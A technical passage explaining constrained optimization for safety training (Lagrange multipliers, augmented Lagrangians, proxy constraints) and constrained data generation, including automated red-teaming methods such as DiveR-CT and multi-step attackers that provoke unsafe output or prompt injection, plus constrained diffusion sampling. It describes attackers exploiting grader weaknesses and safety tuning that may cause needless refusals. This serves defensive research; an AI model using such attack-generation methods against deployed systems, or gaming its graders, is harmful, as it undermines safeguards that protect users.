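A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. When the objective and the constraints are convex in the weights, and some model meets every limit with room to spare, the order of the minimum and the maximum doesn't matter. Without convexity it can. The difference is the duality gap:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge0}\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)\;-\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\min_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)\;\ge\;0.$$

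The left-hand term is the constrained problem. The right-hand term is the dual problem of finding the best multiplier, assuming the model always minimises the Lagrangian.

Suppose only three assistants are available, and the limit on harm is again 1%.

| Harm rate | Usefulness loss | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 − λ |
| 1% | 7 | 7 |
| 3% | 0 | 2λ |

The right choice is the assistant at 1%, with a loss of 7, but no value of the multiplier λ gives it the lowest total. The harmful assistant has the lowest total when λ is below 3, and the useless one does when λ is above 3. The dual problem reaches its best value of 6 at λ = 3, where these two assistants tie, leaving a gap of 1 from the right choice's loss. Training would jump back and forth between the harmful assistant, which breaks the limit, and the useless one, which is needlessly restrictive. Cotter and colleagues draw a geometric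 version in which every minimiser of the Lagrangian lies in a corner of a rectangle and all four corners are infeasible.

The gap disappears wherever random mixtures count as solutions and the limits apply to averages. In the table, for example, using the 0% assistant two-thirds of the time and the 3% assistant one-third of the time gives an average harm of 1% and an average loss of 6.

This is why *constrained Markov decision processes* behave better than their lack of convexity suggests. Their policies can choose actions at random, so a mixture of two policies is equivalent to another policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for a general class of policies, and approximately zero for policies that a sufficiently flexible model represents. According to *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the constrained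 problem therefore seems no harder than the unconstrained one, apart from the fairly simple task of finding the multipliers.

A zero duality gap means that the dual problem gives the correct multiplier and objective value. The last step can still fail, because several models may tie for the optimal value of the Lagrangian at that multiplier and some of them may be infeasible, as with the two assistants at λ = 3.

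The same reasoning carries over to text. Because a language model samples its answers, a mixture of two models' answers is itself a possible distribution of answers, which one large enough network could imitate. Elenter and colleagues make the idea precise with a bound from earlier work:

$$\text{gap}\le M\nu\,(1+\lVert\tilde\lambda\rVert_1).$$

Here ν measures how closely the network can approximate any function in a richer, convex class. M bounds how fast the losses change with the model's outputs, and the last term adds up the multipliers for a slightly tightened version of the problem. The gap is small if the network is flexible and the multipliers are small. Elenter and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, the models that minimise the Lagrangian at the best multipliers nearly meet the limits. The losses must be convex in the model's outputs, as common losses are, but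 need not be convex in its weights. Because ν is hard to compute for a large network, the bound is more useful for explaining why the method often works than for certifying a particular model.

A flexible policy does not always eliminate the duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the environment's probabilities are known only to lie in a range, and the policy must handle the worst case in that range. The duality gap is positive in this example, but it vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value.

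### Penalising only the violation

A simple alternative to a multiplier is a large penalty that applies only beyond the limit. In the example with the limit at 1%, such a penalty can be linear or squared:

$$(x-3)^2+\gamma\max(0,x-1)\qquad\text{or}\qquad(x-3)^2+\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\max(0,x-1)^2.$$

A fixed penalty on the whole cost, cx, gives a harm rate of 3 − c/2 percent, so only c = 4 gives exactly 1%, while c = 6 lowers the rate to zero and needlessly reduces usefulness. By contrast, penalties on the violation behave like the penalties for relaxing a limit in resilient constrained learning, so the linear one gives exactly 1% for every γ at or above the multiplier of 4. Ramirez and colleagues criticize fixed penalties but exempt classical penalties on the violation.

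The squared penalty leaves some violation. The harm rate settles at 1 + 4/(2 + σ) percent, so σ = 8 gives 1.4%, and reaching 1.01% takes σ = 398. A penalty that steep requires tiny training steps.

Violation penalties also work poorly with small batches, because a batch may not show whether the model exceeds the limit overall. Suppose the limit is 1%, a model gives harmful answers to exactly 1% of risky requests, and each batch contains 100 such requests. About 26% of batches will contain two or more harmful answers, so a penalty computed on each batch would be applied in those cases even though the model meets the limit. A multiplier works better because it adds up the results across batches, so those above and below the limit largely cancel out.

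### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. For one constraint, in the form that Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, use, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta,\lambda)=f(\theta)+\frac{1}{2c}\Bigl(\bigl[\lambda+c\,(g(\theta)-\varepsilon)\bigr]_+^2-\lambda^2\Bigr).$$

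When the model exceeds the limit ε by an amount v, the added term equals λv + cv²/2, where λ is the multiplier and c is the penalty coefficient. Once the model is below the limit by more than λ/c, making it safer no longer reduces this term. After each round of training, the classical method sets the multiplier to $[\lambda+c\,(g-\varepsilon)]_+$, where g is the measured value of the constrained quantity and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero.

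With c = 8, the harm rate in the worked example falls from 1.4 to 1.08 to 1.016, compared with 3 to 2 to 1.5 under the plain method. The multiplier rises from 0 to 3.2 to 3.84. The squared term produces most of the early reduction in the harm rate, and the multiplier removes the violation that a squared penalty alone would leave.

The extra curvature can also close a duality gap. With c = 4 and λ = 0, the totals for the three assistants in the earlier example become 9, 7 and 8, so training selects the assistant with a 1% harm rate, which no plain multiplier could make it do. This happens because the penalty for a 3% harm rate is now disproportionately larger than the penalty for a 1% rate.

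In *AL-COLE*, Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) proved that the gap is zero under broad conditions. The losses must be continuous and bounded, the objective must have a lower bound, and the weights of good, nearly feasible models must stay bounded. Convexity is not required. Under stronger smoothness conditions, finite values of the multiplier and the penalty coefficient are enough. The guarantee for the trained model also assumes that successive rounds come ever closer to the lowest possible value of the augmented Lagrangian, which nobody can check for a large neural network.

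Boero and colleagues tested AL-CoLe on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. The constraints limited how much a prediction could change when only the person's recorded gender or race changed. With the ordinary Lagrangian, switching the gender changed the final model's prediction in 7.6% of cases. With AL-CoLe's augmented Lagrangian, this fell to 1.5%, with slightly better accuracy and much steadier multipliers. A random mixture of models from the ordinary method did about as well, so AL-CoLe's main advantage is that it produces a single usable model. The test covered only one small classification task, and results may differ for harmful text.

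A larger c damps the oscillation more, but it makes the problem numerically harder and can slow training. The right value depends on the solution, which isn't known in advance, so developers usually start with a small c and raise it when violations don't shrink fast enough.

### Multipliers that react to the trend

Another repair leaves the Lagrangian alone and changes how the multiplier moves. Write $v_t$ for the violation in round t, negative if there is slack. The optimistic update is

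$$\lambda_{t+1}=\bigl[\lambda_t+\eta_\lambda v_t+\omega\,(v_t-v_{t-1})\bigr]_+.$$

If the violation is already shrinking, the last term is negative and holds the multiplier back. In the example with small steps, setting ω to 5 removes the overshoot, so the harm rate falls steadily towards 1% and the multiplier rises steadily towards 4. However, progress is slower. The rate is still 1.08% after 20 rounds, just over the limit, so a developer might set the training limit slightly below the required one.

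Stooke and colleagues took this rule from control engineering, where it is called proportional-integral control, and added a third term that responds to how fast the cost is changing. They reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks.

Stooke and colleagues' improved multiplier did less well in *Saute RL* (2022), which compares several methods during training on a simulated car task. The average safety cost was 13.72 with the improved multiplier, 16.65 with the ordinary one and 19.88 with no constraint. In the worst 1% of runs, the cost was at least 83 with the improved multiplier and 64 with the ordinary one. Even after considerable tuning, the improved multiplier brought no significant gain. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, which had an average cost of 0.22, but it suggests that steadier multipliers don't guarantee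 safe behaviour on a hard task.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien showed that the optimistic update is closely related to the augmented Lagrangian. When the constraints are equalities, the two methods produce the same sequence of models if ω = c and their starting points match. When the constraints are upper limits, the sequences differ, but both methods settle at the same solutions. This relationship explains why the optimistic update works. If the program takes several model steps between multiplier updates, however, the equivalence fails after the first step, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself.

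For language models, Li and colleagues use optimistic updates for both the model and the multiplier. Their algorithm first makes a trial update of each, then uses the results to correct the real update. If the policy can be any distribution over answers, they prove that the last model converges to the best feasible one at a geometric rate. The theorem assumes that some policy meets the limits with a margin, that the scores are bounded, and that the starting model gives every allowed answer some probability. For an actual network, the theory guarantees only that the model ends up in a region around the solution, and the size of that region depends on the errors in each update.

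Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the plain version became less safe. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilise the plain method. The experiment therefore shows that the optimistic version tolerates bad settings better, but does not show whether it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned. They evaluated the answers with reward and cost models, without human judges.

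Lu and colleagues get a guarantee for the last policy differently, by rewarding randomness in the policy, so that each multiplier has a single best policy instead of several tied ones, and by shrinking the multiplier slightly in each round. Getting within ε of the solution takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ policy updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. This is the fastest proven rate among primal-dual methods that don't assume every policy can reach every state. Lu and colleagues also reach $1/\varepsilon^2$ without that assumption, but with a method that has to find a nearly optimal policy before each multiplier update. The proof for the primal-dual method covers only tables of actions and a simple family of policies, not neural networks.

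### Keeping each model near or inside the limit

A trust-region method prevents large swings by restricting how far a policy can move at once. The best known is Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. In outline, each step solves

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,\quad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

where J is the expected reward, $J_C$ is the expected cost, and D measures the distance between two policies. The program has data only from the current policy, so its estimates of reward and cost are reliable only nearby. Within that region, a theoretical bound keeps every new policy close to the limit. The constraint is part of each step, so there is no multiplier that has to build up over many rounds.

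Constrained Policy Optimization takes considerable extra computing time because, as Stooke and colleagues describe it, the method has to project the new weights and then search backwards for an acceptable step. In an earlier comparison on Safety Gym, simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better. *Saute RL* likewise reports an average cost of 16.75 for Constrained Policy Optimization on the car task, practically the same as for the ordinary Lagrangian method.

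Projection is more direct. The program takes an ordinary step and, if the result is infeasible, moves to the nearest feasible point. This works well when the limit applies to the weights themselves, for instance when their total size must not exceed a given value. It is harder to apply to the company's limit on harmful answers, because the set of weights that produce at most 1% harmful answers has no known shape, and nobody has a quick way to compute the nearest point in it.

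Developers can sometimes build the constraint into the architecture so that no setting of the weights violates it. For example, a robot's controller might end in a function whose output never exceeds the permitted force. In the worked example, writing the harm rate as $x=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and training $z$ would keep $x$ below 1 from the first round. Real developers can't set the harm rate directly. They can only guarantee properties they can write as a formula on the output, and they can't write "harmless" that way.

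Ramirez and colleagues recommend using such structure wherever it exists. For large networks without it, they suggest starting with primal-dual training and moving to the augmented Lagrangian if the multipliers oscillate.

### Limits on error rates

Any of these methods that relies on gradients has trouble with the constraints that are easiest to understand, such as a limit on the false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags every item that scores above zero, and 10 out of 1,000 harmless items do. A tiny change to the weights might move one of those scores from 0.30 to 0.29, but the item is still flagged and the false-alarm rate is still 1%. As the weights change, the rate stays flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Its gradient is zero on the flat parts, so a gradient step has no direction to follow.

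The common solution is to replace the count with a smooth proxy. One choice is the hinge, max(0, 1 + s) for an item with score s, which is never smaller than the count but can be much larger. If the 10 flagged items have a score of +1 and the other 990 have a score of −0.9, the average hinge is 11.9%, although the true rate is 1%. A limit of 1% on the hinge would needlessly force the detector to miss harmful items. Other proxies can underestimate the count. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that training on such substitutes can over-constrain a model or fail to meet the original limit.

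Proxy constraints avoid this by using both quantities. The multiplier update requires only the value of a constraint, so it can use the true rate g. The model update requires a gradient, so it uses the smooth proxy $\tilde g$. In simplified form:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\bigl[\lambda_t+\eta_\lambda\,(g(\theta_t)-\varepsilon)\bigr]_+,\qquad\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_\theta\bigl(\nabla f(\theta_t)+\lambda_{t+1}\nabla\tilde g(\theta_t)\bigr).$$

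The proxy determines only the direction in which the model moves. The strength of that movement depends on whether the real limit holds, so a proxy that overestimates the rate does less damage.

In *Two-Player Games*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan tested the idea on census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among people who really did, the classifier had to recognise members of each protected group at no less than 95% of the overall rate. These are the results on new data:

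| Method | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge in both updates | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| True rate for the multiplier, hinge for the model | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

With the hinge in both updates, the classifier far exceeded the requirement and lost accuracy. With proxy constraints, it had the same error as the unconstrained classifier, and it met the 95% requirement in training but narrowly missed it on new data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) reduce such slippage by updating the multipliers on a separate set of data, in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*.

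The two updates no longer optimize the same function, so the usual theory of the Lagrangian doesn't apply. The available guarantee is for a mixture of models, and it requires a more elaborate multiplier update than the simplified one above.

Unlike a detector, a language model samples its answers, so its expected rate of harmful answers changes smoothly as their probabilities change. Reinforcement learning can estimate the gradient of that rate from samples. The more important proxy here is the cost model, which stands in for human judgement. The same division of labour could help, with the cost model guiding every training step and a smaller number of careful human ratings setting the multiplier.

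## Generating data under safety constraints

Developers constrain generated data for two opposite reasons. When testing a model, they want prompts that make it break its safety rules in as many different ways as possible. When generating something for direct use, such as a robot's path, they want samples that never break a rule.

### Finding varied failures

Early red-teaming models earned rewards according to how unsafe a classifier judged the target model's responses to be. Curiosity Red Teaming, a later method, added rewards for variety and a penalty for gibberish, all with fixed weights. In simplified form, its problem is

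$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(x)+\beta\,u(x,y)-\kappa\,n(x)\bigr].$$

Here π is the generator, x is a prompt it writes, and y is the target's response. D(x) measures how much the prompt differs from earlier ones, u is the unsafe score between 0 and 1, and n is a score for unreadable text. In the same notation, the DiveR-CT problem of Zhao and colleagues is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[D(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[u(x,y)]\ge d,\quad\mathbb{E}[n(x)]\le\nu.$$

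Both methods also reward randomness and penalize drift from the generator's starting version. DiveR-CT replaces the fixed weights β and κ with two multipliers that change during training. The limit on unreadable text keeps the generator from achieving variety through strings of random characters, which differ from almost everything before them.

Both limits apply to averages, so some prompts will not provoke an unsafe response. This matters less than it would for a chatbot's answers, because developers can discard those prompts and use the rest to retrain the target or to train a classifier that guards it.

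Zhao and colleagues also changed how D(x) measures differences in meaning. Curiosity Red Teaming compares each new prompt with all earlier ones and averages the similarity, which works worse as the history grows. Suppose the generator finds an unusual prompt whose similarity to each of 1,000 earlier prompts is 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical. After it has written that prompt 50 times, the average similarity of another copy is only 0.14, so the copy looks original. DiveR-CT compares a new prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbors, so after 16 copies, the next one has an average similarity of 1.

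The main experiments targeted a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A prompt counted as successful if the response's unsafe score was above 0.5. The last column below measures the variety of wording among successful prompts, which is roughly the number of truly different prompts as a share of the total.

| How the method treats the unsafe score | Measure of meaning | Success rate | Variety of wording |
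|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.9 | 16 nearest | 86.9% | 0.728 |
| Fixed weight of 1.0 | all earlier prompts | 86.8% | 0.526 |
| Limit of 0.7 | 16 nearest | 68.6% | 0.964 |
| Limit of 0.7 | all earlier prompts | 69.2% | 0.896 |
| Fixed weight of 0.4 | all earlier prompts | 69.2% | 0.559 |
| Limit of 0.5 | 16 nearest | 48.5% | 0.969 |
| Fixed weight of 0.4 | 16 nearest | 48.1% | 0.848 |
| Fixed weight of 0.3 | all earlier prompts | 44.4% | 0.767 |

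With a limit of 0.7, DiveR-CT scored 0.964 for variety, against 0.559 for the fixed weight at nearly the same success rate. DiveR-CT also used a new measure of meaning, but the constrained method already reached 0.896 with the old one, so most of the improvement came with the constraints. The constrained method also did better when both methods used the new measure and had success rates of about 48%. The limit on unreadable text contributed very little, since variety fell only from 0.964 to 0.961 when Zhao and colleagues turned that limit back into a reward.

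This evidence has some weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues ran each method three times, and the 0.559 has a spread of ±0.149. The constrained method with the old measure of meaning also showed no improvement over the fixed weight on another measure of wording, based on how many phrases the prompts share (0.792 versus 0.802). Two measures of variety in meaning did favor the constraint.

It is also unclear why the constraint should help. Because the limit applies to an average, a more harmful response still increases the generator's reward while the multiplier is above zero. If everything else stayed the same, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would define the same trade-off between harm and variety. But the reward for variety depends on the history of prompts, which grows throughout training, so the weight needed to hold success at 70% probably changes too, and a multiplier can adjust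 accordingly.

The same reasoning explains why fixed weights are hard to set. A weight of 0.4 gave 69% success with the old measure of meaning and 48% with the new one, while DiveR-CT's success rate stayed close to the limit in all three settings. When Zhao and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat models, Curiosity Red Teaming's success rate dropped sharply at its default weight, and DiveR-CT had more successes and more variety.

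Developers still have to choose the limit. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced successes by about 18 per 100 prompts and raised the variety of wording from 0.728 to 0.964. Lowering it again to 0.5 reduced successes by another 20 and raised variety by only 0.005. On this target, at least, 0.7 looks like the better choice.

### Fooling the classifier, and training on the results

A generator that maximizes a classifier's score may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, which is called over-optimization. Zhao and colleagues tested for this by scoring the prompts with a second classifier not used in training. The method that rewarded only harm had much lower success on the second classifier than on the first. The drop was generally larger for methods with higher success on the first classifier. When success on the first classifier was comparable, DiveR-CT had higher success on the second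 than the other methods.

The second classifier, from the Danish language-technology project DaNLP, was an odd choice because it was built to detect hate speech in Danish, while these models worked in English. The test reasonably supports the conclusion that the rival methods fit the first classifier too closely, but it is weak evidence of how harmful the responses were.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the first classifier with Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm. DiveR-CT found a group of cybersecurity failures that neither competing method found. The constraint can make prompts more varied, but the classifier determines what counts as a failure.

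To fix the failures they found, Zhao and colleagues paired each successful prompt with a refusal drawn at random from a list of 50, mixed these pairs with twice as many ordinary instructions and answers, and fine-tuned the target on the mixture. Prompts from DiveR-CT made the target more resistant to three sets of harmful test prompts than prompts from Curiosity Red Teaming did, and prompts from the method that rewarded harm alone were the least effective.

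Fine-tuning did not generally reduce the target's scores on four benchmarks of general ability. But those benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so they do not measure whether the target has started refusing harmless requests, which is a risk when every new safety example ends in a stock refusal. The company with a 0.5% limit on needless refusals would need to measure them separately.

The results support using a limit to control the trade-off between success and variety, but all the targets were small models from before 2025. It is unknown how much variety the same method would add against a current frontier model.

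### Multiplying rewards instead

Red teaming can also produce varied prompts without any constraint. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the task in two. They first had a language model write a long list of specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. They then trained an attacker to pursue those goals over several attempts, and rewarded it for trying something new each time. The reward is a product:

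$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{variety}}\times R_{\text{length}}.$$

The second factor keeps the first attempt close to an example written for the goal, and the third rewards later attempts for differing from earlier ones. A factor stays constant for any attempt it doesn't apply to. The last factor discourages the attacker from padding prompts with irrelevant text to make them look different.

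Multiplying the success and variety scores stops the attacker from giving up on either aim. Suppose an attempt scores 0.9 for success and 0.2 for variety. If the reward were the sum, an attacker that let variety fall to zero would still earn 0.9 out of 1.1, but with the product it would earn nothing. The product doesn't set a minimum for either score, though. If the developers need a success score of at least 0.7, an attempt that scores 0.6 for success and 0.3 for variety falls short, yet it earns 0.18, the same as one that scores 0.9 and 0.2.

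Beutel and colleagues tested attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. When they rewarded only harmful output, the attacker succeeded 96% of the time, but its variety score was 0.02. An untrained attacker scored 0.24 for variety but almost never succeeded. Their full method, which rewards variety of style in particular, reached 79% success and a variety score of 0.14. Curiosity Red Teaming reached 69% and 0.08, with a spread of 42 percentage points in its success rate across three runs.

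In one part of the design, Beutel and colleagues averaged two scores instead of multiplying them. The scores measured success at provoking harmful answers, one using a general moderation classifier and the other using the test for the specific goal. The attacker mostly optimized for the first score and ignored the second. Under the full method, only 3% of attempts achieved their specific goal. Multiplying the scores or setting a minimum for the second might have prevented this, but Beutel and colleagues did not report trying either.

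The method worked better on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or a tool's output lead a model away from its user's request. Here the specific test was the only measure of success, so the two scores could not conflict. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and variety fell only from 0.23 to 0.20.

These results don't show whether multiplying rewards works better than using constraints, because DiveR-CT and the method of Beutel and colleagues were tested against different models and used different measures of variety. Multiplying rewards requires no Lagrange multipliers or limits, so it suits a team that wants to increase every reward without a set target. A constraint is more useful when developers know how many successful attacks they need. Both approaches depend on automatic graders, and Beutel and colleagues warn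 that an attacker may be rewarded for finding a weakness in the grader rather than in the target model.

### How variety disappears

More recent evidence shows how quickly an attacker's attempts become less varied when it is rewarded only for success. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker with 14 billion weights against a smaller defender, updating the attacker twice and the defender once in each round. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for any other.

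Tava measured variety as the average distance in meaning between attacks that the attacker wrote for the same harmful request. After 12 rounds, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's variety. Over the same period, the success rate of first attempts against the original defender rose from 0–4% to 58–85%.

In two of the three runs, variety rose before it fell, in one of them to 166% of its starting value after two updates. Tava counted a loss as clear if at least a quarter of the variety was gone. No run met this criterion after four or eight rounds, but all three did after 12. One family of strategies made up 14% of the successes in the first three batches of training attacks and 63% in the last three. A developer who checked variety only at the start of training could easily miss the decline.

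The attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to look more alike on this measure, which may explain part of the measured loss. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, 68% to 72% of the variety remained. The confidence intervals reached above 75% but stayed below 100%, so a loss is likely but its size is uncertain. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which can make the intervals look more precise than they are.

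The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the reward, the moving defender or something else in the training caused the loss of variety. It also didn't test a remedy. One possible remedy is to turn the criterion into a constraint and maximize success while keeping at least 75% of the starting variety. DiveR-CT does the reverse, maximizing variety under a constraint on success.

### Limits on a whole distribution

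Research on generating data where every sample must be safe to use usually relies on diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until it produces a sample, such as an image or a path. A trained network estimates which change would make the current sample more like the training data. Developers can constrain what this network learns or correct each sample as it forms.

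Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, constrain the learning. Their problem is

$$\min_p\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i\,\|\,p)\le b_i.$$

Here p is the distribution that the model generates, q is the distribution of the training data, and each $q_i$ is a distribution that the developers want the model to cover, such as images of an underrepresented group. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as p covers the other one less well. Training alternates between the network and the multipliers, and the ideal solution is a mixture:

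$$p^*=\frac{q+\sum_i\lambda_i q_i}{1+\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

For example, with one constraint and a final multiplier of 0.25, 80% of the samples come from $q$ and 20% from $q_1$. If the distributions don't overlap, the result of Khalafi and colleagues simplifies further, and group $i$'s share of the samples is $e^{-b_i}$. A limit of $b_i = 2.3$ gives the group about 10% of the samples, and a limit of 1.6 about 20%.

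This makes the method better suited to guaranteeing that something appears than to guaranteeing that something never does. If $q_1$ contains only permitted samples, a limit of $b$ still allows up to $1-e^{-b}$ of the model's samples to fall outside the permitted set, which is 9.5% for a limit of 0.1 and about 1% for a limit of 0.01. A limit of 0.01 would satisfy a rule like the company's 1% limit, but only a limit of zero would rule out every violation, and the model would then have to copy $q_1$ exactly.

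Khalafi and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the distribution a real network learns and the ideal mixture. The bound shrinks as the number of denoising steps grows, except for errors from the network's limited flexibility and imperfect training. It applies to the distribution as a whole and does not guarantee anything about any particular sample.

In experiments, the constraints made generated images more balanced and closer to real ones. When three digits were made rare in a training set of handwritten digits, the constrained model produced those digits more often. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 15.9 to 13.4 on the digits and from 19.6 to 11.6 on photographs of faces.

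A constraint can also preserve a model's existing abilities while it learns something new. Khalafi and colleagues trained a model on every digit except 9 and then fine-tuned it on nines. Without a constraint, it soon overfitted to the new digit. When they limited how far it could move from the original model, it produced all ten digits, and its FID was 25.2 instead of 45.9.

### Projecting each sample

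If no sample may break the rule, the constraint has to apply to each one. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, do this by projection, moving the sample to the nearest permitted point after every denoising update:

$$x\leftarrow P_C\bigl(x+\gamma\,s_\theta(x,t)+\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\xi\bigr),\qquad P_C(z)=\arg\min_{y\in C}\lVert y-z\rVert^2.$$

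C is the set of permitted samples, $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the best direction, γ is the step size, and ξ is random noise. Developers can often describe C directly, for instance as paths that avoid certain obstacles, unlike the set of safe weights for a language model.

The guarantee holds when the permitted set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside the set. An obstacle breaks this condition because a line between two safe positions may pass through it. The program can then get stuck while searching for the nearest safe point.

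Projection nevertheless worked in the obstacle test, in which Christopher and colleagues generated paths across two maps with obstacles that were absent during training. All the projected paths avoided collisions, compared with 77.1% on one map and 53.3% on the other for an ordinary diffusion model guided by the map. Running a standard optimization program on the finished paths didn't improve those figures, which suggests that the timing of the correction matters. The projected paths were about as long as the others.

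Enforcing the constraints takes extra computing time because the program has to solve an optimization problem at every step. It can save time by starting each search from the previous solution, or by leaving the early steps unconstrained, which affects the quality of the samples.

### Tightening the permitted set gradually

Early in sampling, a sample is mostly noise and almost certainly outside the permitted set. Forcing it inside immediately can damage the structure the model is about to build. In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) start with a larger permitted region and shrink it as the noise disappears.

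They describe the permitted set with a barrier function h, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. They then add a relaxation r, which is large enough at first to include the starting noise and falls to zero by the last step. With the steps numbered down from K to 0, each correction must satisfy

$$h(x_{k-1})+r_{k-1}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha\Delta t)\,\bigl(h(x_k)+r_k\bigr),\qquad 0<\alpha\Delta t\le 1.$$

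The relaxed margin h + r starts nonnegative, and the condition keeps it nonnegative at every later step. At the end r is zero, so h itself is nonnegative and the finished sample is permitted. This proof doesn't require the permitted set to be convex.

Suppose a sample is a single number that starts at 5 and must be at most 1 after four steps, so that h(x) = 1 − x. In the simplest case, where αΔt = 1, an even schedule limits the sample to at most 4, 3, 2 and 1 after successive steps. If the model's first step takes the sample to 4.5, the program moves it to 4. If the model's next steps take it to 2.9, 1.8 and 0.9, the program makes no further corrections. Projection at every step would have moved the sample from 4.5 straight to 1.

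Gadginmath and colleagues always choose the smallest correction that meets the condition. They argue that corrections distort the output less while the noise is still high, and give a bound that divides the penalty for a correction by the square of the noise level. The bound can't hold exactly as stated, because the program chooses each correction after it has seen the noise. In the example, every final value that would have been above 1 ends up at exactly 1, which the original model has zero probability of producing, so the divergence between the two distributions is infinite.

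The images support the idea better. Gadginmath and colleagues asked a bedroom-image generator to darken the lower third of each picture. Projection produced what looked like a strip of black tape, while the barrier method produced dark furniture that fitted the room. This comparison is based on example pictures, not measurements.

Every finished sample met its constraints in all of Gadginmath and colleagues' experiments, which also covered simulated physics and a robot that pushes a block. The corrections added about 13% to the time needed to generate an image. In a test that fixed one part of the picture, the rest was about 10% less varied than without the constraint. The researchers attribute this to the fixed part limiting what kind of room can surround it.

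The theorem does not fully cover the program they ran. To find each correction quickly, the program treats h as a straight line near the current sample, and they have no bound on how large the accumulated error can get. The largest error in a single step was nearly four times as large when the region shrank mostly at the end as when it shrank mostly at the beginning. The 100% result is encouraging, but it is an experimental finding that the theorem does not guarantee.

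The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Dual training | Projection | Barrier functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | the learned distribution | each sample, at every step | each sample, within a shrinking region |
| Guarantee | closeness to the best mixture, none for a single sample | permitted samples if the set is convex | permitted samples if every step meets the exact condition |
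| Cost | repeated training, with ordinary generation afterwards | an optimization problem at each step | about 13% more time in the image test |
| Main result | more balanced images, with FID down from 19.6 to 11.6 on faces | 100% collision-free paths, against 77.1% and 53.3% | 100% of samples permitted in all experiments |

Correcting each sample is the better choice for a hard rule that can be written as a formula. The barrier method looks preferable when projection would spoil the output, but the evidence for that is still limited. Dual training is the right choice for requirements about proportions, because no single image can be balanced or unbalanced.

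### When only a classifier can describe the permitted set

Many image generators remove noise from a compressed code, then use a decoder to turn the finished code into a picture. The corrections are therefore made to the code, even though the rule applies to the picture. Gadginmath and colleagues point out that their guarantee then holds only up to the decoder's error.

In *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025) decode the latent code into an image during generation, measure how far the image is from the permitted set, and adjust the code to reduce that distance. They repeat this until the violation is small enough. How well the method works depends on how precisely they can measure a violation.

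Three experiments tested the method on constraints defined by a formula, a simulator and a classifier. The first constraint set a material's porosity, which a program can check by counting dark pixels. The method met it exactly, whereas a model that received the target in its text prompt came within 10% of it in only 31.6% of samples. The second constraint specified how a material deforms under pressure. Checking it required a physics simulator, and corrections took about two and a half minutes per design. The method's average squared error was 1.4, compared with 6.4 for the best earlier method.

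The third rule required the generator to avoid drawing Mickey Mouse, whom Zampini and colleagues used as an example of a copyrighted character. No formula separates images of Mickey Mouse from those of other cartoon mice, so they trained a classifier to tell them apart. The character appeared in 33% of images from a model that was only instructed to avoid him, and in 10% with the corrections. Image quality fell slightly, with the FID rising from 61.2 to 65.1.

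Zampini and colleagues say that the remaining 10% matches the classifier's expected accuracy. If the corrections had fixed every image that the classifier caught, the classifier would have missed about 30% of the offending ones. Some of the failures may have another cause. The program corrected images only in the early steps, so the model could have drifted back towards the forbidden character in the later ones.

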